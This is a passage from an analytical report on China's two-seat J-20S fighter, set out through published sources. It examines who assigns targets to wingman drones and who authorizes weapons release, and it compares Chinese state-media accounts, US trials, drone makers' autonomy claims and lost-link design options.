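Crandall and colleagues studied simpler machines in more detail. Forty students guided simulated robots through mazes while driving a second robot or solving arithmetic problems. Some steered with a joystick, some told the robot what to do at the next junction, and some gave it a series of points to visit. In fan-out terms, the series of points, a higher-level order, gave the robot a longer neglect time. After 30 seconds without attention, that robot was still working at about 40 percent of its capacity, while performance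 under the other two methods had fallen to zero or close to it.

They also tested whether neglect and interaction times could predict how a team performs. They measured these times with 13 people, then asked 24 others to manage three robots each. The predicted completion times were mostly close to the real ones, but in complicated mazes, people who controlled robots junction by junction finished much sooner than predicted. These people had too much to do, so they parked the robots in different areas and ignored any robot that had no goal nearby. An overloaded officer might do the same with drones, though a drone left unattended over enemy territory is at more risk than a robot in a maze.

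Other researchers report much larger groups. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator commanded 8 to 12 robots, and explains that sending one order to many robots cuts the interaction time for each. According to *GURU* (2026), one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds in field studies run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. That person's workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold.

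These results partly support Zhang's argument. A person with no other job should be able to handle more drones than a pilot can, and this advantage matters most when the drones often need help or permission. None of the participants in the strike or maze experiments was also flying a fighter, so these studies cannot show how much attention a pilot has to spare.

### The price of the second seat

Only the general drawbacks of the J-20S's second seat are known. Besides the effects on stealth and speed that Zhang described, Army Recognition suggests that the heavier two-seater might need the more powerful WS-15 engine to perform as intended. No published source gives its weight or fuel capacity. A second cockpit needs its own ejection seat, displays and oxygen supply, and on many fighters it takes up room that the single-seat version uses for fuel. Designers can rearrange equipment to limit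 the loss, so the J-20S may not carry less fuel than the J-20. The air force also has to train a second specialist for every crew and risks two people instead of one on each flight.

The U.S. Air Force plans to pair its wingman drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, first with the single-seat F-22, according to The Aviationist's *F-35 Lightning II Takes Control of MQ-20 Avenger During Autonomy Testing* (2026). It is considering other fighters for later, including the two-seat F-15E and F-15EX and the single-seat F-35A.

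American officials have also become more optimistic about how many drones a fighter can direct. Since 2022 air force leaders had spoken of two to five per fighter. In January 2025 Major General Joseph Kunkel, the air force's director of force design, said that the number was "bigger than we thought", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*. He said that fairly simple software had made this possible by reducing the pilots' workload. The exact number is classified. On the same day Jim Taiclet, the chief executive of Lockheed Martin, said that one of its single-seat F-35s could already control up to eight autonomous drones. Neither man published measurements of the pilots' workload, and Lockheed has a commercial interest in promoting the F-35.

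### One pilot with a tablet

Public flight trials so far have been more modest than these claims. On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet-powered drone, over a test range in Nevada. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) called this a first for the American wingman programme. General Atomics ran the flight with Lockheed Martin and the electronics company L3Harris. According to GA-ASI (2025), the General Atomics division that builds the MQ-20, internal research money funded the work, which was meant to show "the art of the possible".

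A later F-22 flight from Edwards Air Force Base in California, reported in February 2026, shows more clearly what the pilot does. According to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026), the pilot told the MQ-20 to manoeuvre, change its route, patrol an area and carry out simulated engagements. General Atomics said that the drone's software used its own sensors "to make independent decisions" while following these commands.

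The F-35 trial announced in May 2026 was less demanding for the pilot, who used a cockpit tablet to send orders to an airborne MQ-20 while the F-35 was on the ground, according to GA-ASI (2026). The trial showed that the tablet and a satellite link worked with the aircraft, but it did not test whether a pilot can direct a drone while flying. The US Navy has tested this harder task in simulation, with F-35 pilots using touch-screen tablets to control several drones during missions, according to NAVAIR's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics*.

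A supporter of the two-seat J-20 could reply that these pilots give only high-level orders and leave the rest to software. American accounts support this. Helfrich, an air force official, said in MOAA's *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development* that pilots at first wanted to control "every minute thing" a drone did, but asked to see less as they grew more comfortable. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit developing tactics for the drones, described their software as "essentially the pilot in the seat" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*.

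This reply explains how one pilot can manage, but it also weakens the case for a second seat. A drone that needs a 15-second order after every five minutes alone takes up less than 5 percent of someone's time, which even a busy pilot might spare. People outside the cockpit can also do some of the work. Air Data News' *US Air Force tests how small teams will operate* describes a 2026 exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in which personnel gave tasks to a YFQ-44A, one of the new wingman drones, from several locations during a mission.

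The argument for a second seat is stronger if its occupant must check each target and approve each shot. The American trials do not settle whether a lone pilot could also do this. The engagements in the F-22 trial were simulated, and the published accounts do not mention who, if anyone, had to approve the shots. Kunkel ruled out fully autonomous drones as not "compliant with the American way of war", so American pilots may face the same extra work in combat. But inferring from the second seat that its occupant approves shots would be circular, because AVIC may have added the seat for jamming, managing sensor data or one of Fu's more ordinary reasons.

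The single-seat J-20 may also be able to direct drones. The Aviationist's *China Shows GJ-11 UCAV Flying with J-20 in First Public Clip* (2025) concludes from a Chinese film that it can, but footage of aircraft flying together does not prove that they are exchanging orders.

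## How state television divides the work between the two seats

Between September 2025 and November 2026, Chinese state media described the rear-seat officer's job in increasing detail. Commentators on the Beijing parade spoke of a "mission commander" and hedged about the drones. Fourteen months later, CCTV listed the officer's duties. They include giving other aircraft their combat tasks, which covers target assignment, the fourth of the six steps in a strike. None of the Chinese accounts mentions the fifth step, release authorization, and the several foreign reports that say who holds that power disagree.

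### The parade commentary of September 2025

Fu Qianshao, a former air force officer, described the second seat in two different ways. He told *Global Times* that older two-seaters used the back seat for training or operating weapons, and that the J-20S's "may not have been for these tasks" (quoted in 19FortyFive's *F-35 Doesn’t Have This*). But in *Sky's no limit* (Zhao 2025), published in *China Daily* the next day, he described an operator who does much of a traditional weapons officer's work, running the jamming equipment or coordinating the fighter's own strikes with those of attack drones.

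Coordinating two sets of strikes means assigning each aircraft its targets and timing, and perhaps changing the mission orders. It does not include giving permission to fire, because two aircraft can follow a common schedule while each gets its permission from somewhere else. Fu also said only that the J-20S was "likely" to do electronic warfare or guide drones to targets, presenting these as alternatives.

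That week, Zhang Xuefeng said the second pilot can control (控制) wingmen. This is still the strongest wording in any of the Chinese accounts, and later speakers mostly used milder verbs.

### The anniversary broadcast of January 2026

CCTV covered the J-20S again in January 2026 and broadcast a list of its abilities, which SlashGear's *China Claims Its Newest Stealth Fighter Jet Can Strike Maritime Targets* quotes in English. The list is close to the one AVIC gave in 2024. It includes "tactical command and control" and "manned-unmanned teaming operations" but does not divide them between the seats. Canal 26's *Una potencia asiática demostró su poderío aéreo* (2026), from Argentina, credits the air force itself with the disclosures, which would give them more weight, but United Daily News' *共軍雙座殲-20可對海打擊* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on the American outlet USNI News, names CCTV as the source.

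Zhang also gave CCTV an interview, which Reuben Johnson retells in 19FortyFive's *J-20S*. In Johnson's version, the pilot can complete a mission alone or hand parts of it to other aircraft, while the second crew member controls and coordinates the drones. Handing over part of a mission could include assigning a target, which would make that the pilot's job. But by "the pilot" Zhang may have meant the whole aircraft, which he also compared to a football team's number 10 (a quarterback in Johnson's version).

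According to Johnson, the broadcast also said that the J-20S could act as a "forward tactical airborne command post". A later article on the same website has "forward tactical airborne command node" instead, also credited to state television. No Chinese original of either phrase has surfaced, and neither appears in the list of abilities quoted from the broadcast. The closest Chinese wording is AVIC's 2024 phrase "tactical command and control".

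The word "forward" adds a location to AVIC's wording. Large radar aircraft have to stay well behind the front because they are easy to detect and vulnerable to long-range missiles, according to El Español. A stealth fighter might direct a battle from close to enemy airspace or inside it. But the terms "command post" and "command node" only identify the aircraft as the source of orders, not which orders it would give.

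### Wei Dongxu and Wang Mingzhi

Two more commentators appear in a March 2026 Vietnamese article from VietTimes, which credits the Chinese portal QQ News. The original Chinese text has not been found, so the verbs they used are known only in Vietnamese.

Wei Dongxu discussed attacks on an enemy's defences at sea. He said the J-20S could lead (*dẫn dắt*) other stealth fighters and several attack drones in firing on ships, and that its two crew members could work together to find and locate targets. The crew's joint work is therefore detection and identification, while leading the attack covers mission orders and probably target assignment. "Lead" cannot by itself mean approving each shot, because Wei used the verb for both drones and crewed fighters, whose pilots still fire their own missiles.

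Of the tasks Wang Mingzhi listed for the aircraft, "command and dynamic decision-making" comes closest to release authorization. The others included merging information under heavy threat, improving the allocation of tasks, and coordination. The Vietnamese word for "command", *chỉ huy*, is the local form of 指挥 (*zhihui*), so Wang very probably used that verb. "Dynamic" decisions are presumably those that someone makes in flight as the situation changes, which could include decisions to fire or to change route. Wang gave these tasks to the aircraft as a whole, and he also listed "intelligent decision support", which suggests that software would prepare some of the decisions.

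VietTimes reports that the front-seat pilot flies and fights, while the one behind coordinates the drones, processes data and handles jamming. It does not attribute this division to anyone. CCTV gave a very similar account in November.

### The report of 1 November 2026

CCTV's report marked ten years since the J-20's first public appearance. HK01 has the fullest Chinese text of the report, and Lianhe Zaobao reports the commentator Wang Mingliang's remarks in nearly the same words, so both are probably close to what CCTV broadcast.

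The television report describes the rear-seat officer twice, in different terms. HK01 presents the division between the seats as part of the report's own narration, which calls the person in the back an operator (操作员) and puts him in command of uncrewed formations. Wang then calls the same person a "system controller" (系统控制员), who runs the fighter's own sensors and communications and also serves "other aircraft" (其他的飞机). Global Times attributes some of the narration to Wang and shortens his list of the controller's duties.

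| Chinese wording | Literal meaning | Global Times' English | Step in a drone's strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Front seat, narration* | | | |
| 空战制敌、战术操控 | Defeating the enemy in air combat; tactical handling | "flying and air combat" | None; this concerns the J-20S itself |
| *Rear seat, narration* | | | |
| 无人编队指挥 | Commanding uncrewed formations | "manage unmanned aircraft formations" | Mission orders, target assignment |
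| 态势统筹 | Overall handling of the battle picture | "coordinate battlefield information" | Detection, identification |
| 智能协同 | Intelligent coordination | "support intelligent collaboration" | No particular step |
| 对地对海任务规划 | Planning missions against land and sea targets | "plan missions against targets on land and at sea" | Mission orders |
| *Rear seat, Wang Mingliang* | | | |
| 提供情报信息 | Providing intelligence | "manage information" | Detection, identification |
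| 提供目标指示 | Indicating targets | "assign targets" | Between identification and target assignment |
| 分配作战任务 | Allocating combat tasks | "assign targets" | Target assignment |
| 协调控制 | Coordinating and controlling | "coordinate operations" | Changes after assignment, perhaps abort |

The English version translates 指挥 (command) as "manage", which is softer. It also doesn't show that the report uses 指挥 for the drones, while Wang's list of duties covers aircraft in general.

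Wang's "other aircraft" may well include crewed ones. The same report describes the J-20 fighting alongside J-16 and J-10C fighters, tankers and early-warning aircraft. When the rear-seat officer gives a J-16 crew a target, that crew can decide when to shoot within its orders. If Wang was thinking of crewed aircraft, he would have had no reason to mention permission to fire. A drone has no crew, so assigning it a target leaves open who or what decides when to shoot.

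In the example of the two GJ-11s and the missile-guidance radar, suppose the officer assigns the left-hand drone to attack the radar. The task might include permission to fire, so the drone fires once it is in range and its software has confirmed the target. Or the drone might fly to its launch point and wait for the officer to approve the shot. The task might also go to the operator in the command cabin, who gets permission from her own commander and releases the weapon. "Allocating combat tasks" accurately describes the officer's role in all three cases, so the phrase supports the claim that the rear-seat officer assigns targets but doesn't establish who authorizes the shot.

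"Coordinating and controlling" could in principle have a broader meaning. Zhang used the verb 控制 ("control") for wingmen in 2025, but Wang joined it to "coordinating" and applied it to fighting as a system (系统作战), which suggests keeping several aircraft working together. That would naturally include calling off an attack. It might also include approving a weapon's release, but this phrase is not enough to establish that.

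Wang was more certain about the officer's role than the aircraft's. He said that the J-20 "may" have a wider role, but that the person in the rear seat was "obviously" (显然) a new kind of commander of an air combat system. This still doesn't establish who performs the fifth step, because a commander can delegate it.

### Who said the J-20S can "guide drones to carry out strikes"

The earliest known source for this phrase is Song Zhongping, a commentator and retired officer, whom Zhao quoted in *China Daily* on 10 November 2024. Citing "an introduction from the AVIC", Song said that the aircraft had good situational awareness and could therefore serve as a small early-warning platform. He then said it could also guide drones to carry out strikes, but it is unclear whether he was still citing AVIC. The strike claim was probably his own, because AVIC's spokesman said in the same article only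 that the aircraft could "team up" with uncrewed planes.

The idea appeared earlier, in a 2022 animation that the South China Morning Post attributes to CCTV. The newspaper says the animation shows a two-seat J-20 controlling a formation of stealth drones as they carry out strikes, though "controlling" is the newspaper's own word for what the pictures show.

Later articles gave Song's remark more authority than he had. The Defence Ministry relayed the *China Daily* article, and Airforce Technology described another commentator quoted in it as an expert "cited by the MND" (the ministry). 19FortyFive's article on the parade names Song but presents his words as part of a ministry report. Harry Kazianis, in 19FortyFive's *China’s New J-20S Stealth Fighter Puts a Human*, calls the unnamed speaker "AVIC-linked". He is sensibly cautious about the claim, but he advises readers to treat it as the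 manufacturer's framing when it came from a commentator.

Fu made a similar remark in September 2025, saying that the aircraft was "likely" to guide drones to their targets. This was also reported as confirmation. Another 19FortyFive article states that state media, in its coverage of the parade, confirmed that the rear station was designed for guiding uncrewed aircraft.

### What the foreign retellings add

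The Chinese accounts don't say who approves a weapons launch, and the foreign accounts that add details about this step differ. One says the front-seat pilot decides, another allows the rear-seat officer to decide, and a third has the drones launch weapons without naming anyone who approves. They can't all be right, and the disagreement suggests that the writers filled in the missing step themselves.

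Johnson's article of January 2026 is the earliest known source for the claim that the front-seat pilot makes "engagement decisions". The phrase appears only in the article's opening summary. In the body, where Johnson retells the broadcast, the front-seat pilot has no such exclusive power. Kazianis later says that "Chinese state media and affiliated commentators" plainly described the same division of labour, but none of the Chinese accounts contains it. The closest is CCTV's phrase about defeating the enemy in air combat, which came some ten months after Johnson's article and concerns the pilot's own fight. If "engagement decisions" means only deciding when the J-20S fires its own missiles, the claim is plausible but does not concern the drones.

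Kazianis also writes that the rear-seat officer could direct an estimated four to six drones, "potentially directing weapons release". He gives no source for either point, and neither AVIC nor CCTV has published a number. He contrasts American reliance on software with a Chinese approach that "keeps a person in the loop". The second seat does not show this, because the officer in it could assign targets to drones that fire under permission given before take-off.

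English-language coverage also includes the claim that a human pilot keeps "final kill authority". None of the Chinese accounts from the parade to November 2026 contains an equivalent claim. It is also unclear which seat would hold that authority, because "human pilot" could mean either crew member.

After the November report, El Español wrote that the operator reassigns targets as priorities change, and that drones release their weapons on coordinates assigned from the fighter. Reassigning targets is a fair elaboration of allocating tasks. By this account, the fighter's crew also chooses where the weapon lands, but El Español did not identify who permits the release. In Vietnam, Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc muốn biến tiêm kích J-20 thành “sở chỉ huy bay”* described the drones as semi-autonomous and added that, depending on their design, they could launch weapons directly, though the CCTV text contains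 neither detail.

Other differences come from dropped hedges. Fu said in 2025 that the J-20S could count as a "5.5th generation" fighter "if it does have the ability to command loyal wingmen". DefenseMirror kept this condition, but 19FortyFive's account of the parade omitted it and said the aircraft deserves the label. However, Lenta.ru's *В США рассказали о задачах китайского J-20* (2026), a Russian summary of Johnson's article, restored some caution by writing that the second pilot "is believed" to be able to control drones.

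### Why the accounts do not mention permission to fire

The air force may not have settled the rule. Commentators were still using "may", "if" and "likely" well after the aircraft had apparently reached a unit. Photographs from June 2025 showed a J-20S with 172nd Air Brigade markings, according to 19FortyFive's parade article. Johnson writes that this brigade trains instructors and develops training programmes for new aircraft, so crews are likely to be trying out procedures there.

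El Español points out that constant transmissions to the drones could reveal the J-20S to enemy sensors. If the crew had to approve every shot, they would add radio traffic just when the drones are close to the enemy's defences. Giving permission before take-off would let the fighter stay quiet, but nobody could then reconsider a target without breaking radio silence. An air force might well want to test both approaches before choosing a rule.

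Secrecy would explain the same silence. According to United Daily News, the J-20S's weapons load and its ability to strike ships remain unclear even though CCTV advertised the role. Knowing the firing rule would be at least as useful to an opponent. If every shot needed permission from the J-20S, an opponent could stop the drones from firing by jamming its links. Jamming would achieve much less if headquarters had given permission in advance. But a general statement that a human approves each shot would reveal less, and American officials have made one in public. CCTV also let a GJ-11 operator talk about a live strike in November 2026, so drones releasing weapons is not a forbidden subject on Chinese television.

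The journalists may not have been interested in who handles the drones. The November report was an anniversary feature that also covered the J-20S's new engines, a smoother canopy line and an optical sensor with eight lenses instead of six. It assigns air combat to the front-seat pilot and strike planning to the rear-seat officer, but does not explain which of them fires the J-20S's own weapons at a ship or a ground target. The air force almost certainly has a rule for this, because two people cannot share a cockpit and its weapons without one. Since CCTV left that rule out, its silence about the drones is poor evidence that no rule exists for them.

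Lack of interest is the simplest of the three explanations for the broadcasts, and it is compatible with either of the others. It fits the interviews less well, because Zhang, Fu and Wang Mingliang all discussed the rear-seat officer's job in some detail, and permission to fire would have been an obvious thing to ask about. The published accounts do not show whether anyone did.

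## What the drone makers say the drones decide for themselves

Chinese drone makers have said more than the television commentators about what software does in an attack, and at least one has mentioned human permission. Before the Zhuhai show of December 2026, Feihong, which makes the FH-97A, said that the drone can find and attack targets by itself "after human authorization". The phrase leaves unclear who gives the authorization and what it covers. Taken literally, it also means that approval comes before the drone has found anything. Feihong belongs to the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a state-owned space and missile group, and not to AVIC, so it can speak with authority about its drone but not about the cockpit of the J-20S.

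### A sensor, a magazine and an assistant

Fan's November 2024 article quotes an unnamed developer who said that a wingman can be a sensor, an ammunition store (弹药库) and the pilot's "intelligent assistant" (智能助手). Each drone would filter and merge what it detects to help the pilot decide, and the pilot would become the commander (指挥员) of a formation.

Deng Shuai, Feihong's chief designer for uncrewed systems, had said almost exactly the same thing two years earlier at the 2022 Zhuhai show, in an interview with Fan Wei and two colleagues for the Chinese edition of *Global Times*, *“带刀侍卫”来了!* (2022). Deng was describing the FH-97A, while the 2024 version applies his words to wingmen in general and weakens "is" to "can be". Liang (2026), in *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention*, reuses another passage of the 2022 article and credits it to "a technical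 expert". The apparently separate developers' statements of 2022, 2024 and 2026 therefore all come from one interview.

Deng gave the drone mostly information work, which corresponds to detection and part of identification. The drone would "assist the pilot in making decisions" (辅助飞行员作出决策), so the decisions stay with the pilot, though Deng did not list them. Software filtering can still influence those decisions, because the pilot cannot consider a contact that the software has dropped.

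The 2022 article describes one form of teamwork, "cooperative targeting" (协同瞄准), in detail. The FH-97A flies ahead of the formation, collects data accurate enough to aim a missile, and sends it back over a link that is hard to intercept. The crewed fighter then fires before the enemy does. A pilot launches the fighter's own missile, so the question of whether the drone may fire does not arise. But according to the same article, the FH-97A can also carry eight small air-to-air missiles in its internal bay and more weapons under its wings and body. Nobody quoted in the article explains who would approve their launch.

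A promotional film at the 2022 show went further than the interview. According to China Times' *影》F22看招！近看殲20和忠誠僚機 珠海航展大秀戰力*, it showed FH-97As that could identify and track aircraft in flight and attack a single opponent together from all sides. Someone or something must assign that target to all the drones, but the newspaper's summary does not mention a person doing this or approving the shots. However, a promotional film would probably not dwell on either step.

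According to the 2022 article, Feihong's earlier drone, the FH-97, drops munitions that link up with one another after release and attack as a swarm. Recalling the drone at that point would not stop the attack, so a person would have to send the abort command to the munitions themselves.

Deng also said that the FH-97A's data link works with China's various in-service aircraft and that the crewed aircraft needs no extra equipment. If so, the pilot of an ordinary single-seat fighter could at least exchange data with the drone, which weakens the case for a special command aircraft. The fan-out formula suggests that the number of drones that pilot could direct depends on how often each one needs attention. Deng spoke throughout of "the pilot" and never mentioned a second crew member.

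### "After human authorization"

The FH-97A shown in 2022 was a display model, but by December 2026 it had become a full-size aircraft. *China’s FH-97A Loyal Wingman Drone Reappears As A Real Aircraft* (Newdick, 2026) reports photographs of it in flight testing, including one of it taking off from a runway. The aircraft that arrived at Zhuhai has air force markings, but *China showed the FH-97A drone in Zhuhai, which appears to be full-sized* (UA.News, 2026), a summary of the American coverage, notes that these do not prove the drone is in service.

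HK01's *FH-97A真機珠海航展首度曝光！ 改回背部進氣自主空戰閉環解密* (2026) quotes the developer, Feihong, as saying that after human authorization (人工授權後) the drone autonomously completes a "kill loop" of reconnaissance, control, strike and assessment (偵、控、打、評). The verb 授權 (authorize) has no object here, so Feihong could have meant permission to fire at a particular aircraft, to start hunting, or to switch the drone to autonomous operation. 人工 means only that a human gives the authorization, and that human could be in either seat of a J-20S, in a ground station or at a headquarters.

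HK01 gives its own account, in which the drone flies into dangerous airspace, searches for targets and sends what it finds to the crewed aircraft behind it. Once the pilot there gives permission to fire, the drone locks on, launches its weapon and checks the damage by itself. The newspaper says this keeps the final decision in human hands.

That explanation changes the order of events. Suppose an FH-97A is flying 50 kilometres ahead of a J-20S. On HK01's reading, the drone reports an enemy fighter at 10:20, the crew approves an attack on it at 10:21, and the drone then fires. On the literal reading, the drone's mission orders authorize it at 10:00 to attack enemy aircraft in a certain area. At 10:20 it finds a fighter and fires without anyone having looked at that fighter. A human has authorized the attack in both cases, but the fifth step, release authorization for a particular target, takes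 place only on HK01's reading.

Pravda.ru, a Russian outlet that is a weak source on military technology, also reports that the drone detects and engages targets after an operator's permission. This keeps the literal order, with permission before detection, but refers to an "operator" where HK01 refers to a pilot. The report may repeat the same company text, so it adds little.

The literal reading follows the Chinese more closely, but the text is a sales description rather than a firing procedure, and it may list all four parts of the loop simply to show how much the drone can do. Feihong also has a commercial reason to be vague. HK01 expects the FH-97A to appeal to medium-sized military powers that cannot afford separate drones for reconnaissance and air combat, and each buyer would want to set its own rules on firing.

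### "Autonomous collaboration" and Song's two forms of teaming

Liang writes that the new drones in the September 2025 parade were capable of "autonomous collaboration". The Chinese was probably 自主协同, though this is a guess from the English. The phrase means only that the drones can coordinate without someone directing each move. They might just keep formation and avoid collisions, or their software might assign targets among them. Liang applies the phrase to armed reconnaissance drones, wingmen, air-superiority drones and shipborne helicopters together, so it is too general to show how any of them handles its weapons. Janes reports that Chinese announcers at the parade called two tailless designs "unmanned air dominance planes", a label that describes the drones' job but not how much of it they do alone.

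Song Zhongping was more cautious in Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability* (2026). He said on 16 November that crewed and uncrewed aircraft may work together in air combat in two ways. In one, a crewed aircraft controls drones that attack, detect or guide at longer range. The other needs "true air-combat drones", with artificial intelligence good enough to accompany a crewed fighter as wingmen. Song said these drones are still in development and not yet a reality.

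This seems to contradict what officials said about the parade. Aita quotes Major General Wu Zeke, a parade organizer, as saying that everything on show would be "active-duty main battle equipment", and concludes that the new stealth drone was probably already going into mass production. Both statements can be true if the drone enters service before its software lets it fight alone. The air force could fly it under close control, as in Song's first form, and give it more independence later. Aita calls it "only a matter of time" before drones with artificial intelligence make strike decisions.

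Feihong's claim for the FH-97A is harder to reconcile with Song's remark, because a drone that completes the whole loop in air combat sounds much like Song's idea of a genuine wingman. But the FH-97A was in flight testing when Feihong made the claim, so the company may have meant what the design is supposed to do. Song does not speak for the company or the air force, but unlike Feihong, he is not selling the drone.

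Song distinguished the two forms by the drone's skill and did not say who would authorize a weapon's release in either. In a close air battle, positions change within seconds and a person some distance away cannot steer the drone well enough, so a genuine wingman has to manoeuvre by itself. It could still wait for a person to approve the shot, and a simple drone with little skill could fire under permission that headquarters gave before take-off.

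### AVIC's dual-mode fighter

On 4 December 2026, three days before the Zhuhai show was due to open, *Global Times* reporters saw in AVIC's exhibition area two models of what the company calls a light dual-mode fighter, one with a cockpit and one without. *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept designed for both manned, unmanned operations* (Fan and Liang, 2026) reports that the aircraft would fly at up to Mach 1.5 and about 15,000 metres. It would carry about 600 kilograms of weapons internally to preserve its stealth and another 3,400 kilograms externally.

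China has turned retired J-5, J-6 and J-7 fighters into target drones or other uncrewed aircraft. The commentator Fu Qianshao told Fan and Liang that he knew of no case in which crewed and uncrewed versions of a current fighter had been built on the same production line. The United States considered this for the F-35 but never did it. Without a cockpit and life-support equipment, the uncrewed version would have room for more fuel and could fly further.

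Fu said that a typical use would be for one crewed fighter to command several uncrewed versions of itself. He argued that the shared design would make command simpler, because pilots would understand the performance and limits of the aircraft they were directing. The article quotes nobody from AVIC on how the two versions would work together.

This argument is reasonable for target assignment, because a pilot who knows her own fighter's range and speed can judge which of its drone copies can reach a target in time. But knowing how the aircraft flies does not help her predict whether a drone's software will mistake an airliner for a bomber, which she would need to know before letting it fire without her approval.

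The concept also competes with the J-20S. If pilots of a light fighter can command drone copies of it, the air force does not need a two-seat heavy fighter in every drone formation. But these are only models, and AVIC has not announced a customer or a date for a first flight.

### Software that writes the strike plan

Feihong's other exhibit for the 2026 show is Hongshan, an upgraded control system that moves decisions away from the drone and the fighter. It connects drones with uncrewed ground vehicles and boats. According to Global Times' *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (2026), the system merges reconnaissance data, simulates the battle, generates strike plans with artificial intelligence and assesses the results. The company plans to send commands from a control centre at the show to a base in Inner Mongolia, about 2,600 kilometres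 away.

A strike plan from Hongshan would contain many target assignments. The person approving it might check each one, or might approve the plan as a whole because the attack is due to start in two minutes. The company says the system offers "traceability", which presumably means it records who ordered what. Such a record could show who approved a plan, but not how carefully that person read it.

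China's air force has similar planning software. Zhang Junshe, a military commentator, said in Global Times' *Official documentary reveals PLA Air Force intelligent strike-planning system* that artificial intelligence can match targets to weapons and work out when to use each munition. If the drones receive such a plan before take-off, a rear-seat officer may have few targets left to assign.

Distance is another reason to let the drone make decisions. Song said of Hongshan that equipment at the far end of a satellite link needs to decide autonomously to compensate for the delay. If the satellite is in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, a signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to travel up and back down. Sending a picture from the drone and an order in reply therefore takes about half a second, in which a drone flying at 250 metres per second covers 125 metres. That delay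 matters a great deal when the drone has to dodge a missile, but hardly at all when a person is approving a shot at a radar on a hillside, because the person takes much longer to think than the signal takes to travel.

The other previews of the show add little about weapons release. Liang describes two stealth drones displayed without designations. Fu thought one looked like a wingman but saw no weapons bay, and said it could also be a reconnaissance aircraft or a target drone. Global Times' *Bayi Aerobatic Team arrives in Zhuhai, to perform alongside Russian, UAE teams* (2026) lists no flying display of a crewed fighter working with a drone, though the list may be incomplete.

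### When jamming cuts the link

A person can approve a shot during the flight only over a radio link, and a wingman flying ahead of its fighter is poorly placed to receive the signal. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance. If the J-20S is 50 kilometres behind the drone, an enemy jammer is 10 kilometres ahead of it, and both transmit with the same power through similar antennas, the jamming reaches the drone 25 times as strongly as the order, since (50/10)² = 25. Engineers can reduce this disadvantage with antennas that favour signals from behind, or with radios that keep changing frequency. Deng said in 2022 that the FH-97A resists jamming well because of a "smart skin" antenna (智能蒙皮天线), presumably one built into the drone's surface, but he gave no figures.

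Jamming can also cut the link in only one direction. The jammer in this example is much closer to the drone than to the J-20S, so it may block the officer's orders while the drone's pictures still get through. She could then see a clinic beside the target and have no way to call off the attack.

A drone's software can detect a lost link by counting the seconds since the last valid message. After a set time, it switches to a rule loaded beforehand. The four basic designs for that rule rely on human decisions made at different times.

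| Design | Human decision it relies on | When a person makes that decision | What the drone may attack without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return home | Mission orders that set a route back | Before take-off | Nothing |
| Hold fire | Release authorization, which the drone still lacks | After the link returns, if it does | Nothing |
| Finish an approved attack | Release authorization for one target | In flight, before the link fails | That target only |
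| Choose targets within preset limits | Mission orders that set the area, the time and the kinds of target | Usually before take-off | Anything that the software judges to fit |

In the example of the J-20S and two GJ-11s attacking a missile-guidance radar, the rear-seat officer approves the left-hand drone's shot, and a minute later jamming cuts the link. Returning home would leave the radar intact. The drone could instead hold fire and keep watching from nearby, but it would burn fuel and risk being shot down while it waited. Its software would also have to treat the officer's earlier approval as cancelled.

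A drone that finishes approved attacks will fire even though the officer can no longer abort, and the facts may have changed since she approved the target. What it hits depends largely on how its software defines the target. If the software stored a radar's coordinates, the weapon will hit whatever is there now, even if the radar has moved. If it stored the pattern of the radar's pulses, the drone may follow the radar to a new position or attack another radar of the same type nearby. Having the approval expire after a few minutes would limit both errors.

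A drone that chooses targets within preset limits does not need the officer's approval. If the first radar shuts down, the drone can look for another that fits the mission orders. No person has assessed the second radar, so the choice of target depends on the software identifying it correctly. Whether this would pass China's official test of human control is a legal question.

Returning home and holding fire are the safest rules for bystanders, but also the easiest for an enemy to defeat by jamming. Designers can combine the rules. For example, a drone could finish an attack if its approval is less than two minutes old. Otherwise, it could hold fire for ten minutes and then go home.

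Feihong's phrase about human authorization roughly matches two of these designs, depending on how it is read. Read literally, it puts approval before detection, so the FH-97A would choose targets within preset limits. On HK01's reading, the drone would finish an attack that a pilot had approved. But the company was describing normal operation, and the drone may behave quite differently without a link.

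Deng's interview, HK01's account of Feihong's description, and the published accounts of Hongshan and the dual-mode fighter include no rule for what a drone should do when it loses its link. Song's remark about satellite delay comes closest, but it covers only orders that arrive late. The makers may have given a rule elsewhere, perhaps in manuals or in talks with buyers, and an air force could load a different one for each mission.

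## What the air force has shown: formation flights, simulators and a first live strike

China's air force has shown the GJ-11 flying with J-20s, and in November 2026 CCTV described the drone's first live strike, which two operators controlled from the ground. No known film or training report shows a fighter's crew, in either seat, ordering a drone to fire.

### The GJ-11's service record

China first displayed the GJ-11 at the National Day parade in Beijing in 2019. Its design was not yet final, according to *「踹門利器」 攻擊11實彈任務首發命中 央視曝多項細節*, an article in World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper published in the United States. At the Zhuhai air show in 2021, the drone's two belly bays were open, and Global Times reporters saw several guided bombs in each.

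In October 2025 The War Zone reported satellite images of three GJ-11 drones at Shigatse, an air base in Tibet. In November Beijing had still not officially confirmed that the GJ-11 was operational, according to The Defense Post's *China’s GJ-11 Combat Drone Flies With J-20, Hints at Manned-Unmanned Ops*. State media now date its entry into service to an air force film from that month, which foreign reporters took as a strong hint that the drone was in service or close to it.

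Zhang Xuefeng gave CCTV estimates of the drone's size on 15 November 2026, Global Times reported. He estimated that its take-off weight was more than ten tonnes and that its wingspan matched or exceeded that of some light fighters. He said it could carry anti-ship weapons, laser-guided bombs and loitering munitions. A loitering munition's target may be chosen or changed after release.

Satam (2026), in *Our Best Look Yet at China's GJ-11 UCAV*, considers the GJ-11 a fairly high-end aircraft that would be expensive for an air force to lose. China announced on 30 October 2026 that a naval version, the GJ-21, had taken off from and landed on the assault ship *Sichuan*.

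### The film of November 2025

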